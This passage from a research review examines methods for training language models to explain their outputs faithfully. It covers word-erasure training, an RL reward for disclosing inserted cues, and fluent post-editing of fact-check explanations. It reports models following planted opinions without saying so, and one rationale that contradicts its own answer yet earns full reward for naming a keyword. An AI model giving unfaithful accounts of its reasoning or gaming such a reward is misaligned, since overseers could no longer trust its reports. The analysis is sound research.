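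| 7B, sentiment of tweets | 12.0% | 30.0% | 73.7% | 80.4% |
| 7B, SNLI | 19.9% | 45.7% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| 7B, AG News | 24.8% | 19.9% | 75.0% | 53.2% |
| 13B, sentiment of tweets | 14.0% | 25.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| 13B, SNLI | 17.7% | 29.9% | 81.4% | 65.3% |
| 13B, AG News | 18.5% | 28.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |

For many texts, no single word can change the label, so a score of 30% can be close to the maximum. On tweets, the explanations constructed for training scored only 34% for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. With just two possible labels, no other choice of single words could have scored higher, so training brought both models fairly close to the maximum.

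Training sometimes reduced accuracy substantially. On AG News, accuracy fell by about 22 points in both models, although Doi and colleagues describe them as having kept their classification performance. The drop also makes the faithfulness scores harder to interpret. If training left the models less certain of their labels, erasing almost any word would change a label more often. Comparing the effect of erasing the named word with that of erasing randomly chosen ones, as Basu and Chakraborty did for highlights, would show how much this affects the scores.

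The training target and the test both rely on erasing words, so the test closely resembles the training. Results under conditions the model wasn't trained on are better evidence. Training on tweets raised the larger model's score by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 on AG News. The model named words such as "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news items and "not" and "hate" for tweets, so it had learned more than a fixed list of emotional words. Training it to name influential words also made it better at a different task, editing a tweet to change the label the model itself gives it.

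These results don't show that a model can write a faithful sentence, because the study didn't test free prose and fluency can't be judged from a single word. Doi and colleagues also leave open whether the explanations help people predict the model's behavior.

### Rewarding a model for disclosing influence

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, apply training to whole sentences. They record a model's answer to a question, insert something into the question and record the answer again. The model then receives the edited question together with its new answer and writes 16 rationales. Each one earns a reward:

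| | Rationale mentions the insertion | Rationale omits it |
|---|---|---|
| The insertion changed the answer | 1 | 0 |
| The answer stayed the same | 0 | 1 |

Reinforcement learning makes rationales that score above their group's average more likely. The insertion changes the answer in half of the examples, so a model can't do well by always mentioning it or never mentioning it.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on one of two kinds of insertion at a time, using e-SNLI and Social IQa. One kind was a random word, usually an adverb or adjective. The other was somebody's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." They tested the models on new items from those datasets and on two unseen datasets, ComVE and StrategyQA. The scores are phi-CCTs, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the model's answer and its mention in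 the rationale.

| Model and insertion | New items, before | New items, after | Unseen datasets, before | Unseen datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

A phi-CCT of 0.664 is high. If both kinds of error are equally common, about 83% of the rationales earned the reward. But the reward is the phi-CCT applied to one example at a time, so the first two columns show success on the measure that the training optimised. The unseen datasets are a harder test, and only Qwen did well on them, and only with opinions. With random words, its small gain is well within the margin of error.

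Opinions may be easier because, unlike random words, they allow the simple rule of mentioning the opinion whenever the answer agrees with it. The suggested answer is always wrong, so a model that gives it has probably followed the suggestion. A separate explainer could apply the same rule from the question and answer alone, without knowing anything about the model's computation. Researchers could test this by training a different model to write the rationales and comparing the scores, much as Mayne and colleagues compared a model's own explanations with another model's.

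Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. The largest gain on the familiar datasets was Llama's, which brought its score to 0.178. According to the paper's text, Llama had been trained on random words and tested on opinions. In the paper's table, however, that combination scored only 0.057, and the 0.178 came from training on opinions and testing on random words.

A separate experiment used ordinary supervised training to teach the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For insertions of random words, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552. Yet even after this training, the models often gave generic explanations that left out the insertion's influence when Cheah and colleagues asked them to explain their answers.

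These gains are harder to interpret because Cheah and colleagues worked out each insertion's influence only once, before training. If the model's behaviour changed later, the reward encouraged rationales that were accurate about the old model. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final test used the old decisions or the new ones, and it doesn't report how much the decisions or the accuracy changed.

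Some of the printed examples show how narrow the reward is. In one, Qwen had to judge whether "A model is smilingly doing a shoot" follows from a description of a model posing as a soccer player. Adding "smilingly" had changed its answer from yes to neutral. Before training, Qwen wrote that the description doesn't mention smiling. This is a good account of the change, but it received no reward because the detector checked for the word "smilingly". After training on opinions, Qwen gave the same reason using that exact word and was rewarded.

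In another item, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and inserting "tutorially" into one option made Llama switch to the answer that Remy wanted to make sure the directions were accurate. The rationale it generated after training was that Remy would continue *without* worrying about accuracy or about organising the directions in "a tutorially fashion". This contradicts the chosen answer and is poor English, but it received the full reward because it mentions the inserted word.

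Two examples are too few to show that training made the writing worse. Cheah and colleagues found that rationales became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, and that the models weren't simply copying more of the question. The researchers did not measure plausibility or ask people which rationales they preferred. The experiment shows that a reward can make models disclose more of what influenced them, but not whether the disclosures stay readable and convincing. Adding a reward for fluency and varying its weight would test this directly.

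### Editing for fluency

An earlier project explicitly targeted fluency. Fact-checking systems could already pick important sentences from a journalist's commentary on a claim, but the sentences often didn't fit together. In *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*, Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021) presented an algorithm that improves the selected text by repeatedly reordering, inserting, deleting or paraphrasing phrases. A scoring function guides the edits by rewarding fluency and preserved meaning, among other things. Jolly and colleagues report that the results on two datasets were fluent and readable, avoided repetition and covered the important information.

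The algorithm preserves the journalist's meaning. Suppose again that a classifier labels the windmill claim false because of the word "never", and that the system extracts sentences about how much energy a windmill generates. Editing could turn those sentences into an excellent argument for the label that is faithful to its source, but the argument still wouldn't mention the word "never", because the extracted sentences didn't. Post-editing therefore can't make an unfaithful selection faithful, though it won't necessarily make a faithful one worse.

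Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), collects this work along with a separate study on choosing explanatory sentences. In that study, faithfulness is one of the training signals, and part of the procedure is to mask the sentences the model didn't choose.

The two methods could be combined by having a classifier select sentences that are sufficient for its label, then having the editing algorithm make them fluent. Researchers could run the same classifier on both versions to check whether the edits had removed anything it relied on. If the label or its probability changed, they could undo the edits one at a time to find the phrase responsible.
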